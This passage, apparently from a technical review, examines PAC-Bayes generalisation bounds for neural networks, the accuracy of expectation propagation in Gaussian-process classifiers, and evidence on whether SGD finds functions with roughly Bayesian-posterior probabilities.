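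For the convolutional network on MNIST, −ln(1 − 0.134) is 0.1439, and multiplying by 9,999 gives 1,439. Subtracting ln(2m/δ), which is about 13 if δ is 0.05, leaves about 1,430 nats (units of natural logarithm), or P(S) ≈ 10^−620.

The bounds are between 1.5 and 6 times the measured errors, and they rank the three datasets correctly. On CIFAR10 they give almost no information. Coin flips would match all 10,000 labels with a probability P for which ln(1/P) is about 6,900, and the fully connected network's prior gave the true CIFAR10 labels a lower probability than that. The trained network still reached an error of 34%. The bounds also increased with the test error as the researchers randomized more of the training labels.

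Errors in P(S) affect the bound much less than they affect the probability of a function. If EP's estimate of P(S) is wrong by a factor of 10^5, ln P(S) changes by 11.5, which moves the MNIST bound of 0.134 by about 0.001. The same error in only one term of the ratio makes the probability of a labelling wrong by a factor of 10^5. A 10% error in ln P(S) would move the bound only to about 0.122 or 0.146. The success of the bound is therefore very weak evidence that EP gives accurate probabilities for individual functions.

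The guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the numbers in the table, because the theorem requires the exact P(S) and a learner that samples from the posterior, and neither condition holds here. EP's estimate of P(S) can be too high, so a computed "bound" could in principle lie below the true one.

The choice of prior also affects the bound. With a weight variance of 1 for the fully connected network, the bound was higher for MNIST than for Fashion-MNIST, which is the wrong order. Valle Pérez and colleagues also measured the variance of the weights after training and found values about ten times smaller than they had assumed. With these smaller values, the bound exceeded 50% at every level of label corruption. They suggest that SGD may prefer better solutions than random weights would produce. The likelihood may be part of the explanation, because this study used the probit to approximate the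 step likelihood. When the outputs are tiny compared with the probit's noise, each label has a probability of about one half, and the bound approaches 50% whatever the data are.

### Other datasets, architectures and training set sizes

Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound in more than 1,000 experiments on 19 architectures and five image datasets. They trained each network with Adam until it made no training errors and estimated P(S) with the step likelihood and a kernel averaged over random networks.

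The bound was most clearly successful at predicting how test error changes with the size of the training set. Test error usually falls roughly as m^−α, where m is the number of training examples and the exponent α depends mostly on the dataset. The bound fell in nearly the same way, and its exponents correlated well with the measured ones across datasets and architectures. The exact values differed, probably because of systematic errors in EP.

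There is a theoretical reason to expect this. When the training set grows by one example, P(S) is multiplied by the posterior probability of the new label. If that probability is 1 − p with p small, ln(1/P(S)) grows by about p, which on average is the test error at that training set size. So ln(1/P(S)) is roughly the sum of the test errors at all sizes from 0 to m, and the bound is roughly their average. If the test error is b m^−α with α between 0 and 1, this average is 1/(1 − α) times the test error at size m. The bound is therefore optimal up to a constant factor for large training sets.

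By this formula, the bounds and errors of the convolutional network in the table imply exponents of 0.83 for MNIST, 0.59 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.34 for CIFAR10. Valle-Pérez and Louis used the same conversion as one of their two ways of estimating α. The factor 1/(1 − α) is exact only if the chance of error doesn't vary too much between test images. On MNIST that chance varies a lot, so the factor may differ in practice.

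The bound also tracked some differences between architectures. For a convolutional network on 1,000 images of handwritten Japanese characters, it correctly ranked average pooling ahead of maximum pooling, and both ahead of no pooling. With 15,000 training images, the bound correlated clearly with test error across residual, densely connected and other modern networks on all five datasets. The correlation disappeared when the training sets were too small. The bound can't show the effect of the optimiser, because P(S) doesn't depend on one. Its computing time also grows like m³, which limits it in practice to about 100,000 examples.

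Other PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks usually compare distributions over weights, and many exceed 100%. Valle-Pérez and Louis proved that the divergence between two distributions over functions is never larger than the divergence between the weight distributions that produce them. For example, swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. A posterior concentrated around one setting of the weights excludes all the equivalent settings, which increases its divergence from the prior over weights but not the divergence between the corresponding distributions over functions.

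### Is the marginal likelihood a guide to generalisation?

These results suggest using P(S) to choose between models. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) argues against this because the marginal likelihood measures how probable the training data were under the prior, whereas generalisation depends on how well the posterior predicts new data. A vague prior can give the training data a low probability and still lead to an excellent posterior after a few examples.

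The marginal likelihood is a product of one-step predictions, and the first factors, from when the model has seen almost no data, count as much as the last ones. Only the last ones resemble predictions on new data, so the marginal likelihood can be higher for a model that predicts new data worse. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sines and cosines with nine frequencies, then compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only the first three. The larger model predicted new points better once it had seen about 50, but the log marginal likelihood was higher for the smaller model, at 53.8 against 28.9, and would have stayed higher up to 297 points.

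They also ranked 25 convolutional and residual networks on the CIFAR image datasets. With a narrow prior on the weights, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to have higher test accuracy. With wider priors the correlation became negative, even though the width of the prior hardly affected the accuracy.

The experiment with 25 networks provides little evidence about EP estimates because it used Laplace's method on the weights, which heavily penalises models with many parameters. Lotfi and colleagues note that the true marginal likelihood depends only on the functions a model produces, which EP also works with. The example with sines and cosines doesn't have this weakness, because the model is linear with Gaussian noise and its marginal likelihood can be computed exactly.

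The PAC-Bayes bound is compatible with these results. A model with a low P(S) gets a loose bound, which is consistent with a small test error. For the nine-frequency model, the average error over the whole learning history is poor, but the current error is good. This also explains why the MNIST bound is 13% when the error is 2%. The evidence from the 19 architectures suggests that the gap between the average and the current error is usually similar enough across models for P(S) to rank them at 15,000 examples, though not at small sizes. Relying on this would be risky when two models learn at very different speeds.

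The bound holds for a prior chosen before seeing the data, and adjusting the prior to maximise P(S) can overfit. Lotfi and colleagues calculate that covering k candidate models with one guarantee adds ln k to the bound's numerator. For 19 architectures this is 3 nats, which changes a bound at 10,000 examples by 0.0003. Tuning a continuous parameter by gradient ascent searches infinitely many models, so the guarantee no longer holds.

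Their final objection is that the marginal likelihood reflects the average quality of single posterior draws, while Bayesian practice averages the predictions of many draws, which often works better. This objection matters less here because the aim is to explain the behaviour of individual trained networks.

As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose a conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the early factors and keeps only the probability of the later labels given the earlier ones. It favoured the nine-frequency model and correlated positively with accuracy in the network experiments. The ratio of likelihoods is the same quantity. If f gives the test images their true labels, ln P(f) − ln P(S) is the log probability of the test labels given the training labels. The early factors occur in both terms and cancel, so the criticism of P(S) doesn't apply to the ratio.

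The conditional version still failed for the largest convolutional networks, which were accurate but overconfident. The ratio is also sensitive to overconfidence, because it multiplies the probabilities of all the test labels. If the posterior gives the right label of one test image a probability of 10^−7, the log of the ratio falls by about 16, however well the posterior predicts the other 99 images.

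## How accurate expectation propagation is

Every probability computed from a ratio of likelihoods is subject to the errors of two EP estimates. Researchers have measured these errors carefully for Gaussian-process classifiers with standard kernels and about a hundred to a thousand training points. For neural-network kernels, the measurements are fewer, much rougher and not entirely consistent.

### What to measure against

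Researchers usually check EP's approximation to the posterior of the latent outputs against Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which can estimate means, variances and predictions as accurately as needed if run for long enough. In Nickisch and Rasmussen's experiments, EP took about 10 times as long as Laplace's method, and MCMC took more than 500 times as long.

An ordinary MCMC run doesn't give P(S), because the sampler needs the posterior only up to a constant, and P(S) is that constant. Annealed importance sampling recovers it by switching on the data gradually. It raises the likelihood to a power τ that grows from 0 to 1 in T small steps, and multiplies the ratios between neighbouring stages:

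$$P(S) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Z_t}{Z_{t-1}},\qquad Z_t = \int p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{f})^{\tau_t}\;\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{f};\,0,K)\;d\mathbf{f}$$

Z₀ is 1 because only the prior is left at τ = 0. Each ratio is the average, over draws from the previous stage, of the likelihood raised to a tiny power. It is therefore close to 1, and a few draws estimate it well. Li and colleagues, following Kuss and Rasmussen, used 8,000 stages and took the geometric mean of three runs.

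This scheme does not help with the step likelihood, which takes only the values 0 and 1. Raising it to a positive power leaves it unchanged, so the first stage already imposes every label in full, and its ratio is P(S) itself. The comparisons with annealed importance sampling therefore all use the probit or the logistic likelihood.

For the step likelihood, one can integrate over the orthant directly. Alan Genz's method, the standard one, handles the outputs one after another. In the three-input example, the first training output is positive with probability 1/2. Given a positive value f₁, the second is positive with probability Φ(0.577 f₁), which averages 2/3 over the positive values of f₁, so the product is 1/3. With more outputs, each run draws them in turn and multiplies such probabilities, and the estimate is the average product over many runs. Cunningham and colleagues regarded this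 as the state of the art in 2011 and measured EP against it. In many dimensions, though, a few runs with unusually large products contribute nearly all of the average. Zdravko Botev's later method, minimax tilting, shifts the distributions the outputs are drawn from, corrects for the shift with a weight, and chooses the shifts to make the largest possible weight as small as possible. It is practical for orthants of roughly a hundred dimensions. None of the tests below used it.

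### Predictions of ordinary classifiers

Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, compared EP and Laplace's method with MCMC under a probit likelihood. They evaluated predictive probabilities and the marginal likelihood separately, criticizing earlier work for mostly counting classification errors. They found EP "surprisingly accurate".

Three years later, Nickisch and Rasmussen extended the comparison to seven approximations, six datasets, two likelihoods (probit and logistic) and eight kernels. The smallest training set had 100 crabs to classify by sex, and the largest had 767 handwritten threes and fives from the USPS collection. One kernel was that of an infinitely wide network with a single hidden layer.

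The most detailed comparison of latent outputs used the threes and fives, with a kernel whose outputs were so large that the posterior was far from Gaussian. EP's means and standard deviations agreed almost perfectly with those from MCMC, for training and test digits alike. Laplace's method strongly underestimated the size of the means, and its predictions were much too cautious. The variational approximation that minimises KL(q‖p) put the means slightly too far from zero and made the variances slightly too low, so it was a little overconfident. A cruder variational method, which bounds each likelihood factor separately, had the same faults more severely. When the kernel gave small outputs, the posterior was nearly Gaussian and Laplace's method also did well.

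To compare all the combinations, they scored predictions by the information they carry about the test labels. For two equally common classes, the score is 1 bit for a perfect and confident classifier and 0 for guessing. Each method could choose its best result from a 16-by-16 grid of kernel settings. The table counts how often that best result fell below the average or the median of the seven methods, out of 96 combinations:

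| Method | Below the mean | Below the median |
|---|---|---|
| EP | 0 | 0 |
| Variational, KL(q‖p) | 0 | 0 |
| Variational, separate bounds | 6 | 15 |
| Laplace | 31 | 54 |
| Simplified mean-field method from physics | 31 | 51 |
| Independent outputs | 34 | 48 |
| Regression on the labels | 92 | 96 |

Ranking the approximations against each other is weaker evidence of accuracy than comparing them with MCMC, since all seven could be wrong. The ranking does show that EP's success on the digits wasn't limited to one dataset or kernel.

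The Gaussian methods misclassified nearly the same number of test points, because a predicted label depends only on the sign of the latent mean, and all of them got the sign right. At one kernel setting, where EP predicted well, Laplace's method misclassified 16 of the 773 test digits but scored only 0.25 bits. An approximation can therefore have an excellent error rate and still give badly wrong probabilities, which matters for the estimates of P_B(f|S) because they multiply together the probabilities of a hundred labels.

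### The marginal likelihood of ordinary classifiers

Nickisch and Rasmussen found that several methods predicted reasonably well but estimated P(S) poorly. They mapped ln P(S) for the threes and fives, under a logistic likelihood, over a grid of kernel settings. Giving each label probability 1/2 would yield −532. EP's estimate rose above −92 at its best settings. The best values from Laplace's method and from the variational bound lay between −100 and −95, and the method with separate bounds never got above −130. A gap of three nats is a factor of 20 in P(S). The variational figures are lower bounds, so they underestimate ln P(S).

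EP's estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, so their evidence for its accuracy comes from Monte Carlo. They report that the difference between the EP and MCMC estimates in the earlier study was "vanishingly small", and that their own extensive simulations gave the same result.

EP also passed a check that needs no simulation. As the kernel's scale grows, P(S) should level off at its value under the step likelihood. Of the methods mapped, only EP's estimate did this. Laplace's estimate kept falling because its Gaussian stays centred on a peak that drifts towards the origin. Large kernel scales are the most relevant regime here because networks trained until they make no errors belong in it.

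Li and colleagues repeated the test in 2022 on four datasets with 208 to 1,540 points, over a 21-by-21 grid of settings for a single kernel. EP's map of the log marginal likelihood closely matched the one from annealed importance sampling, while the map from the variational bound looked clearly different. They then put the Gaussian sites from variational inference into EP's formula for P(S), and the resulting map was much closer to the one from annealed importance sampling. Much of the variational error therefore comes from the bound itself rather than the sites.

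Choosing kernel settings with this hybrid estimate instead of the variational bound raised test accuracy on the sonar data from 83.6% to 86.0%. On the other three datasets, accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The gain is small, but the method keeps the convergence guarantee of variational inference, which plain EP lacks. It doesn't work for the step likelihood, where the variational bound is −∞ and variational inference provides no sites to use in the estimate.

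All these comparisons are made by eye, between two contour maps whose contours are several nats apart. That is accurate enough for choosing a kernel, but not for the ratio of likelihoods, which requires the difference between two large logarithms to be accurate to 0.7 nats.

### Where EP goes wrong

Cunningham and colleagues tested EP as an integration method, without a classifier, using it to estimate the probability that a Gaussian vector lands in a given region. EP was highly accurate for rectangular regions, such as orthants, where each coordinate has its own limits. For general polyhedra, whose faces cut across several coordinates, it was often accurate but could be "almost arbitrarily wrong". They then used what they learned from the polyhedra to build rectangular cases where EP also fails, so the distinction between the two shapes is not fundamental.

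Redundant constraints are enough to cause trouble, as a small calculation shows. Take a single standard normal variable f and require f > 0, which has probability 1/2. Now write the same requirement down several times. The region hasn't changed, but EP gives each copy its own site:

| Copies of the requirement f > 0 | True probability | EP's fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.442 |
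| 10 | 0.500 | 0.351 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.278 |

If the first copy of the constraint holds, the second must hold too, so adding it should not change the estimate. But EP represents the first copy only as a soft Gaussian site, and the cavity still puts 15% of its probability below zero. The second copy cuts that part off again, so EP counts the same constraint twice. As the number of copies m grows, the estimate falls towards zero, roughly like 1/√(2 ln m).

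In a classifier, the same thing happens when training images are identical and share a label. Their latent outputs are perfectly correlated, so the orthant for m such images imposes the same requirement m times, as above. Image collections contain many near-duplicates, and the kernels of deep networks push all correlations towards 1, so this effect could matter for network kernels.

With moderate correlations the effect is mild. When every pair of outputs has correlation 1/2, there is an exact answer for any labelling. A labelling with k plus signs out of m has probability 1/((m + 1)·C(m, k)), where C(m, k) counts the ways of choosing k items from m. Solving EP's equations for the step likelihood gives these errors:

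| Labelling | Exact probability | EP's relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 labels, all + | 1/3 | −0.2% |
| 10 labels, all + | 1/11 | −1.2% |
| 100 labels, all + | 1/101 | −3.1% |
| 10 labels, five + and five − | 1/2772 | less than 0.1% |

EP underestimates the probability of the labelling in which the labels support one another, but it is almost exactly right for the even split. An error of 3% on a hundred labels would be harmless in any of the experiments on neural networks.

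### What theory says about large datasets

Under some conditions, EP provably becomes more accurate with more data. *Bounding errors of Expectation-Propagation* shows that EP's error in locating the posterior shrinks like 1/n² for n data points, up to one order faster than the error of the Gaussian centred on the posterior's peak. These bounds do not cover step or probit factors. Dehaene and Barthelmé (2015), in *Expectation Propagation in the large-data limit*, analyse the limit in which each likelihood factor contributes very little to the posterior. They remark that EP has very few guarantees for such a widely used method.

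These results suit a model with a fixed number of unknowns, where the posterior narrows and becomes Gaussian as data accumulate. In a Gaussian-process classifier, each training image adds its own latent output, so 10,000 images bring 10,000 unknowns, and each output gets only one direct observation, of its sign. For this reason, Kuss and Rasmussen warn against assuming that the posterior is nearly Gaussian. In the example with correlation 1/2, EP's error grew with the number of labels.

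A more useful approach tries to correct EP's answer for the particular dataset. *Perturbative Corrections for Approximate Inference in Gaussian Latent Variable Models* (Opper, Paquet and Winther, 2013) treats that answer as the leading term of a series and computes further terms. *Approximate Marginals in Latent Gaussian Models* (Cseke and Heskes) improves the approximate distribution of each output, for both EP and Laplace's method, and reports cases in which EP is excellent and Laplace's method fails. A correction term also estimates the error, which would be valuable where no Monte Carlo reference is feasible. The studies of network kernels used EP without such corrections.

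### Network kernels: ten images and a thousand

Valle Pérez and colleagues checked EP much as they had checked the Gaussian-process prior, by comparing its probabilities with how often random networks produced each labelling of ten MNIST images. The probabilities from EP and from Laplace's method both correlated with the sampled frequencies.

This works for sets of up to about ten images, because with more images the rarer labellings soon stop appearing in any feasible sample. For 1,000 images, EP and Laplace's method could only be compared with each other, and the figure of about 10% between their log-likelihoods comes from that comparison. Their agreement is poor evidence that either is right, because both replace the posterior with a Gaussian. On the USPS digits, Laplace's best log-likelihood was also within 10% of EP's, yet the corresponding probabilities differed by a factor of 20 or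 more.

### Network kernels: the Boolean test

Mingard and colleagues ran the most informative test on the small network with seven binary inputs. The network is small enough for Guess and Check, which gives the true posterior without a Gaussian process. They chose a target function, fixed a random training set of 32 of the 128 possible inputs, and drew 10^10 sets of random weights. Counting how often each labelling of all 128 inputs occurs among the draws that fit the training set gives the network's posterior probabilities under the step likelihood.

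The targets had to be functions that random networks produce fairly often, because otherwise too few draws would have survived. Within that limit, the researchers picked seven with different Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure of how poorly the list of 128 outputs compresses. For each target, they compared the true frequencies with samples from EP's posterior and from the exact squared-loss posterior.

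For the simplest targets, EP was close to the true posterior. For more complex targets, it gave far too little probability to the functions most probable under the true posterior. For the most complex targets, no function appeared more than once in the EP sample. The squared-loss samples, in contrast, correlated reasonably well with the true frequencies for all targets.

EP's samples here rely on two approximations, EP itself and an infinitely wide network in place of the real one, which has 40 units per layer. The squared-loss samples use the same infinite-width kernel and tracked the truth, which suggests that the discrepancy comes from EP. This isn't conclusive, because the squared-loss posterior has a different likelihood and its errors could have cancelled.

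Sampled frequencies must add up to 1, so if EP's samples give too little probability to the functions that matter, they must give too much to others. The sample without repeats shows a posterior spread thinly over a vast number of labellings. Mingard and colleagues conclude that EP estimates relative probabilities reasonably well and absolute ones less well. The Boolean results for complex targets are worse than this summary suggests. However, as the researchers point out, these results come from a toy system, and they leave open how large the error is in realistic networks.

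Even the complex targets were rather simple compared with most of the 2^128 possible functions. For a harder target, there would be nothing to compare expectation propagation against, because almost no random network would fit the 32 labels.

### How far off on real data

For real datasets there is no direct sample of the posterior, but totals give some indication. Take the functions that many training runs found, and add up EP's estimates of P_B(f|S) for all of them. If training finds nearly all the functions that matter, the sum should be close to 1. Mingard and colleagues found sums well below 1 and multiplied EP's probabilities by whatever constant brought the total to 1. The constants give the raw size of the shortfall:

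| System | Test labels | Constant | Shortfall per test label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 100 | 3.59 | 1.3% |
| Fully connected network, ionosphere radar data | 50 | 97 | 8.7% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network), film reviews | 50 | 1.15 × 10^5 | 21% |

The last column spreads the constant evenly over the test labels, as if EP underestimated the probability of each label by the same percentage. The MNIST error is only 1.3% per label, which becomes a factor of 3.6 because the likelihood ratio is a product over a hundred labels. An error that small would not show up in tests of single predictions, and it is consistent with EP's good record on ordinary classifiers. A shortfall of 21% per label is harder to reconcile with that record.

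The constants reflect more than EP's error. Mingard and colleagues say that they rescale where the squared-loss calculation shows that the trained networks' functions hold nearly all the Bayesian probability, but this wasn't true of the two systems with large constants. Under squared loss, the functions found by both methods held 43% of the Bayesian probability for the radar data and 54% for the film reviews, partly because the samples were small. If the same fractions apply to the step likelihood, the rescaling overshoots by a factor of about 2, which is minor next to 97 and negligible next to 115,000. For MNIST, they took the constant from one run with the Adam optimiser, whose raw total of 28% was the highest, and applied it to the other graphs of that network.

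The total over labellings with every number of errors is about 0.1. This shortfall is of the same order as the MNIST constant, but it adds little evidence because it may come from sampling too few labellings.

Numerical problems also forced the film-review system to switch from the step likelihood to the probit likelihood. A check on MNIST had shown the two to be nearly interchangeable, but it could not be repeated on the film reviews because the step version failed. The system with the largest constant in the table therefore also had the most training data, an unstable calculation and a different likelihood, and it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

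### Too high or too low?

Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote in 2018 that EP appeared to overestimate probabilities. Two years later Mingard and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers behind the 2018 paper, wrote that EP underestimates them and referred readers to that paper for details. One of these statements may be a mistake, but the experiments differ in ways that could make both true.

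One difference between the 2018 and 2020 calculations is the likelihood. The 2018 paper used a probit in place of the step function, while most of the 2020 calculations used the step function itself. The 2018 paper's ground-truth frequencies, however, came from networks with hard-thresholded outputs. Part of the discrepancy may therefore come from the probit rather than from EP, though neither paper tests this.

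The probit's noise weakens the correlations between the latent outputs, which shifts probability from the labellings that the prior favours to the others. In the three-input example, the noise doubles the variance of each output, so the correlation drops from 1/2 to 1/4. The probability of two plus signs falls from 0.333 to 0.290, and that of a plus and a minus rises from 0.167 to 0.210.

In the ten-image test the effect should be much larger. With weight and bias variances of 1, as in 2018, and pixel values between 0 and 1, the kernel recursion gives typical MNIST images a latent variance of about 1.78 and correlations of about 0.99, mostly because they share the same biases. Suppose for simplicity that every pair of the ten outputs has exactly this correlation. The probabilities, without any error from EP, are then:

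| Labelling of ten images | Step | Probit |
|---|---|---|
| All + | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| One particular split into five + and five − | 0.00004 | 0.00028 |

Under the step likelihood, the two constant labellings, all + and all −, hold 88% of the probability. Under the probit they hold 29%, and the other 1,022 labellings share the rest. A graph with a dot for each labelling would show two dots too low and most of the others too high, by a factor of about seven for labellings split evenly between + and −. The method would therefore seem to overestimate probabilities.

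The 2020 comparisons cover the opposite end of the distribution. They plot functions that trained networks found repeatedly, which are the most probable ones out of 2^100. If an approximation flattens the distribution, lowering the probabilities of common labellings and raising those of rare ones, its estimates will be too high in the first kind of graph and too low in the second. The 2020 paper contains a sign of such flattening. Mingard and colleagues describe EP's error as a power law and suspect that it makes the slope slightly too small when they plot Bayesian against optimiser probabilities on logarithmic axes.

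Another result from 2018 fits the explanation. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared EP with trained networks on Boolean functions under two priors. With the standard deviations of weights and biases set to 10, the latent outputs were so large that the probit's noise could not have mattered, and EP matched the networks closely. When both were set to 1, the correlation between EP and the networks was significantly worse. Changing the variances also changes the correlations between the outputs, so this doesn't settle the question.

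The probit can't explain the shortfalls of the step-likelihood calculations, which include the MNIST constant and the Boolean test. Their error must come from EP itself, the Gaussian-process limit or the numerics. The calculation with repeated constraints shows one way EP can fail: it underestimates the probability of labellings whose labels support one another, and the error grows as the outputs become more correlated. Nobody has worked out whether this effect is large enough to account for a factor of 3.59 on MNIST, let alone the collapse on complex Boolean targets.

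A direct test of EP's accuracy looks feasible. Mingard and colleagues suggest checking some of their results with modern Monte Carlo methods. For a network kernel on about a hundred images, minimax tilting should give the orthant probabilities of both common and rare labellings, under the step and probit likelihoods, without a Gaussian approximation. Comparing EP's estimates with these would show whether EP overestimates or underestimates the probabilities of each kind of labelling. The test would still be about a hundred times smaller than the 10,000-image sets on which the published estimates of P(S) depend.

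## Comparing the approximation with trained networks

The accuracy of EP matters most for the claim that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds each function with about the same probability as the Bayesian posterior assigns to it. Mingard and colleagues argued for this in 2020 and concluded that the architecture, rather than the optimiser, is the main reason neural networks generalise.

### The argument

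Their argument has three steps:

1. The Gaussian-process posterior is close to the posterior P_B(f|S) of the finite network.
2. The optimiser probability P_SGD(f|S) is close to P_B(f|S), at least for the functions that training finds.
3. Among functions that fit the training data, posterior probabilities differ only because the prior P(f) differs. The prior depends on the architecture and the distribution of the random weights, but not on the optimiser.

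If all three hold, the optimiser isn't the main source of the network's inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some functions that fit the data rather than others.

The conclusion needs only rough agreement in step 2. Most labellings that fit 10,000 training digits get about half of the test images wrong, so the puzzle is why trained networks get only 1 or 2% wrong. Mingard and colleagues treat how to improve a good network by tuning its training as a separate question, and they don't claim that the posterior answers it.

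SGD could favour the same functions as the posterior for other reasons, so agreement alone wouldn't prove that SGD has no bias. But the posterior involves no optimiser, so if its samples also make few errors, the prior is enough to produce good generalisation. We need step 2 to conclude that trained networks generalise for the same reason.

### Squared loss on handwritten digits

The cleanest test uses squared loss, which doesn't need EP. Mingard and colleagues trained the odd-and-even network from a million random starting points. They used 10,000 training images, 100 test images, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 0.01, and discarded runs that never classified the whole training set correctly. They also drew a million samples from the Gaussian-process posterior.

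The posterior samples misclassified 1.61% of the test images on average, and the trained networks 1.88%. The two methods had 913 labellings of the test images in common, which accounted for 99.96% of the probability under the Gaussian process and 97.70% under SGD. The same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability for each method. A labelling's probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten, whereas the average labelling that fits the training data has a posterior probability of about 10^−30.

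However, the 913 labellings are far from 913 independent tests. Errors on different images are nearly independent for both SGD and the Gaussian process, so ten hard images can generate 1,024 labellings whose probabilities depend on only ten numbers. Mingard and colleagues found that SGD and the Gaussian process gave similar error probabilities for the hardest images, which they say helps explain the agreement between labellings. So the experiment mostly shows that the same few images are hard for both methods, and to about the same degree. Some of this similarity could come from the images themselves, because an ambiguous digit is hard for almost any classifier. A comparison with an unrelated classifier would show how much.

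The result also held for other networks and optimisers. Adagrad, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size of each weight, gave a similar match. Mingard and colleagues also trained a convolutional network with max-pooling 2,000 times on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. More than 99% of both the trained networks and the posterior samples produced the same labelling, which was wrong on about 2% of the test images.

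### Cross-entropy, and how much of the gap is EP error

Mingard and colleagues plotted the Bayesian probability of each labelling against the probability that the optimiser finds it, on logarithmic axes. With cross-entropy they found a strong correlation, but the points lay further from the line of equality than with squared loss. They attribute most of the difference to EP.

Three comparisons on the same MNIST network suggest that EP underestimates the probabilities of labellings. Networks trained with squared loss and with cross-entropy find the common labellings about equally often, and the squared-loss networks also agree with the squared-loss posterior. The EP estimates, however, are systematically lower than the probabilities from that posterior. This evidence isn't conclusive, because EP uses a step likelihood, which gives a different posterior from squared loss.

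The small Boolean network avoids this problem because Mingard and colleagues could compare trained networks directly with random networks that fit the data, without a Gaussian process or EP. The two sets of probabilities were correlated and of the same order of magnitude for every target function they tried. Training with cross-entropy favoured the most probable functions about twice as much as random sampling did. This difference is small compared with the range of probabilities, but it can noticeably change the average test error when one function dominates.

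So EP probably causes most of the departure from equality on MNIST. The cross-entropy experiments have another weakness, which better EP estimates of the same labellings wouldn't fix. Mingard and colleagues calculated Bayesian probabilities only for labellings that the optimiser had found, then rescaled them to add up to 1. If the posterior gave much of its probability to labellings that training never finds, the graphs wouldn't show it. The squared-loss results make this unlikely for MNIST, but they are weaker evidence against it for the film reviews and the radar data.

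### Where the agreement is weaker

The table compares the squared-loss results for four systems. The last two columns give the share of each method's probability that falls on labellings that both methods found.

| System | Error, Gaussian process | Error, trained networks | Shared, Gaussian process | Shared, trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.61% | 1.88% | 99.96% | 97.70% |
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 5.04% | 5.22% | 54.1% | 77.0% |
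| Ionosphere radar data | 5.41% | 4.59% | 43.1% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, 20% of training labels randomised | 5.80% | 13.4% | 99.3% | 24.3% |

The film-review experiment used only 2,200 trained networks and 26,000 posterior samples, so many moderately probable labellings may have been missing from one sample or the other. The average errors are close. For the radar data, the Gaussian-process samples included nearly every labelling that training produced, and many that it did not.

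The Gaussian process and the trained networks do disagree when some training labels are randomised. On the test set of 50 images, networks trained with SGD on clean labels had a slightly lower error than the Gaussian process, 2.64% against 3.22%. Randomising a fifth of the training labels, which flips about a tenth of them, raised the error of the Gaussian process by 2.6 percentage points and that of the trained networks by 10.8. SGD found nearly all the labellings of the test images with high posterior probability, but three-quarters of its runs produced labellings that never appeared among the posterior samples.

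Mingard and colleagues explain this by the shape of the posterior. With random labels, the probability of a labelling falls less steeply as its number of errors grows, so a few accurate labellings no longer dominate, and smaller influences, such as the path of training, affect the result more. The explanation is plausible, but it limits the claim to data with clean labels. Here the optimiser made a large and harmful difference, and many real datasets contain wrong labels.

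The agreement also weakens with less data. With 1,000 MNIST images instead of 10,000, the labellings found by sampling the Gaussian process accounted for only about 40% of the probability under Adagrad. Peleg and Hein found that SGD clearly beat random sampling with 16 training images, which fits this pattern.

### Optimisers and batch sizes

The posterior is the same for every optimiser, so any difference between optimisers is a departure from it. Mingard and colleagues trained the MNIST network with cross-entropy in several ways:

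| Optimiser | Batch size | Test error at first epoch without training errors | Test error after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% | |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% | 1.73% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% | |
| Adam, learning rate 4 times higher | 512 | 2.14% | |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% | 2.19% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% | 1.01% |

The optimiser probabilities correlated well with the Bayesian ones in all these cases, and Mingard and colleagues describe the differences as second-order effects. That is fair in comparison with an error of 50%, but the differences would matter to someone choosing a classifier, since the worst setting makes 2.6 times as many errors as the best. However, these numbers come from one test set of 100 images, and the researchers caution against using them to rank the optimisers. With squared loss, the effect of batch size reversed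 and larger batches generalised better.

### Why training might resemble sampling

Mingard and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation. The functions that fit the data occupy regions of weight space whose volumes differ by many orders of magnitude. Training will usually reach a vastly larger region from many more starting points, even if the optimiser doesn't sample regions in proportion to their volume. Mingard and colleagues compare this with evolution, where random mutation reaches some RNA structures long before others because many more genetic sequences produce them.

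A more formal argument comes from physics. Gradient descent with a little random noise eventually visits weights θ with probability proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T), where L is the loss, including a penalty on large weights, and T is a temperature set by the noise. This is a Bayesian posterior with a tempered likelihood and prior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) restates the result for SGD, where the noise comes from choosing training examples at random and, for a fixed training set, T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The argument relies on small steps, batches much smaller than the training set, and gradient noise whose covariance changes slowly with the weights.

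Two rows of the optimiser table fit this prediction. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 and multiplying the learning rate by four leaves the ratio unchanged, and the test errors were similar, at 2.20% and 2.14%. This is only suggestive evidence, because the theory describes plain SGD and the experiment used Adam.

The noise in SGD is also stronger in some directions than in others, so even a very long run doesn't settle exactly into the Bayesian posterior. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models long runs as diffusion through a porous material, where some regions are hard to reach. It finds that, for reasonable settings of SGD, the weights settle locally into a tempered posterior, adjusted for how accessible each region is. Most of the runs in the comparison with P_B stopped at the first epoch with no training errors, well before any steady state, so the volume argument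 may be more relevant to them.

Scherlis and Belrose defend a weaker version of the idea, which does not require a steady state. They argue that the architecture makes simple functions abundant in weight space, so the optimiser only has to select among low-loss weights reasonably fairly relative to the prior. This would support the conclusion about inductive bias without implying that SGD reproduces the probability of any particular labelling.

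### What gradient descent does to a very wide network

For very wide networks there is also an exact theory of training, which doesn't assume that SGD samples from anything. Lee and colleagues showed that a sufficiently wide network stays close to its linear approximation around the initial weights:

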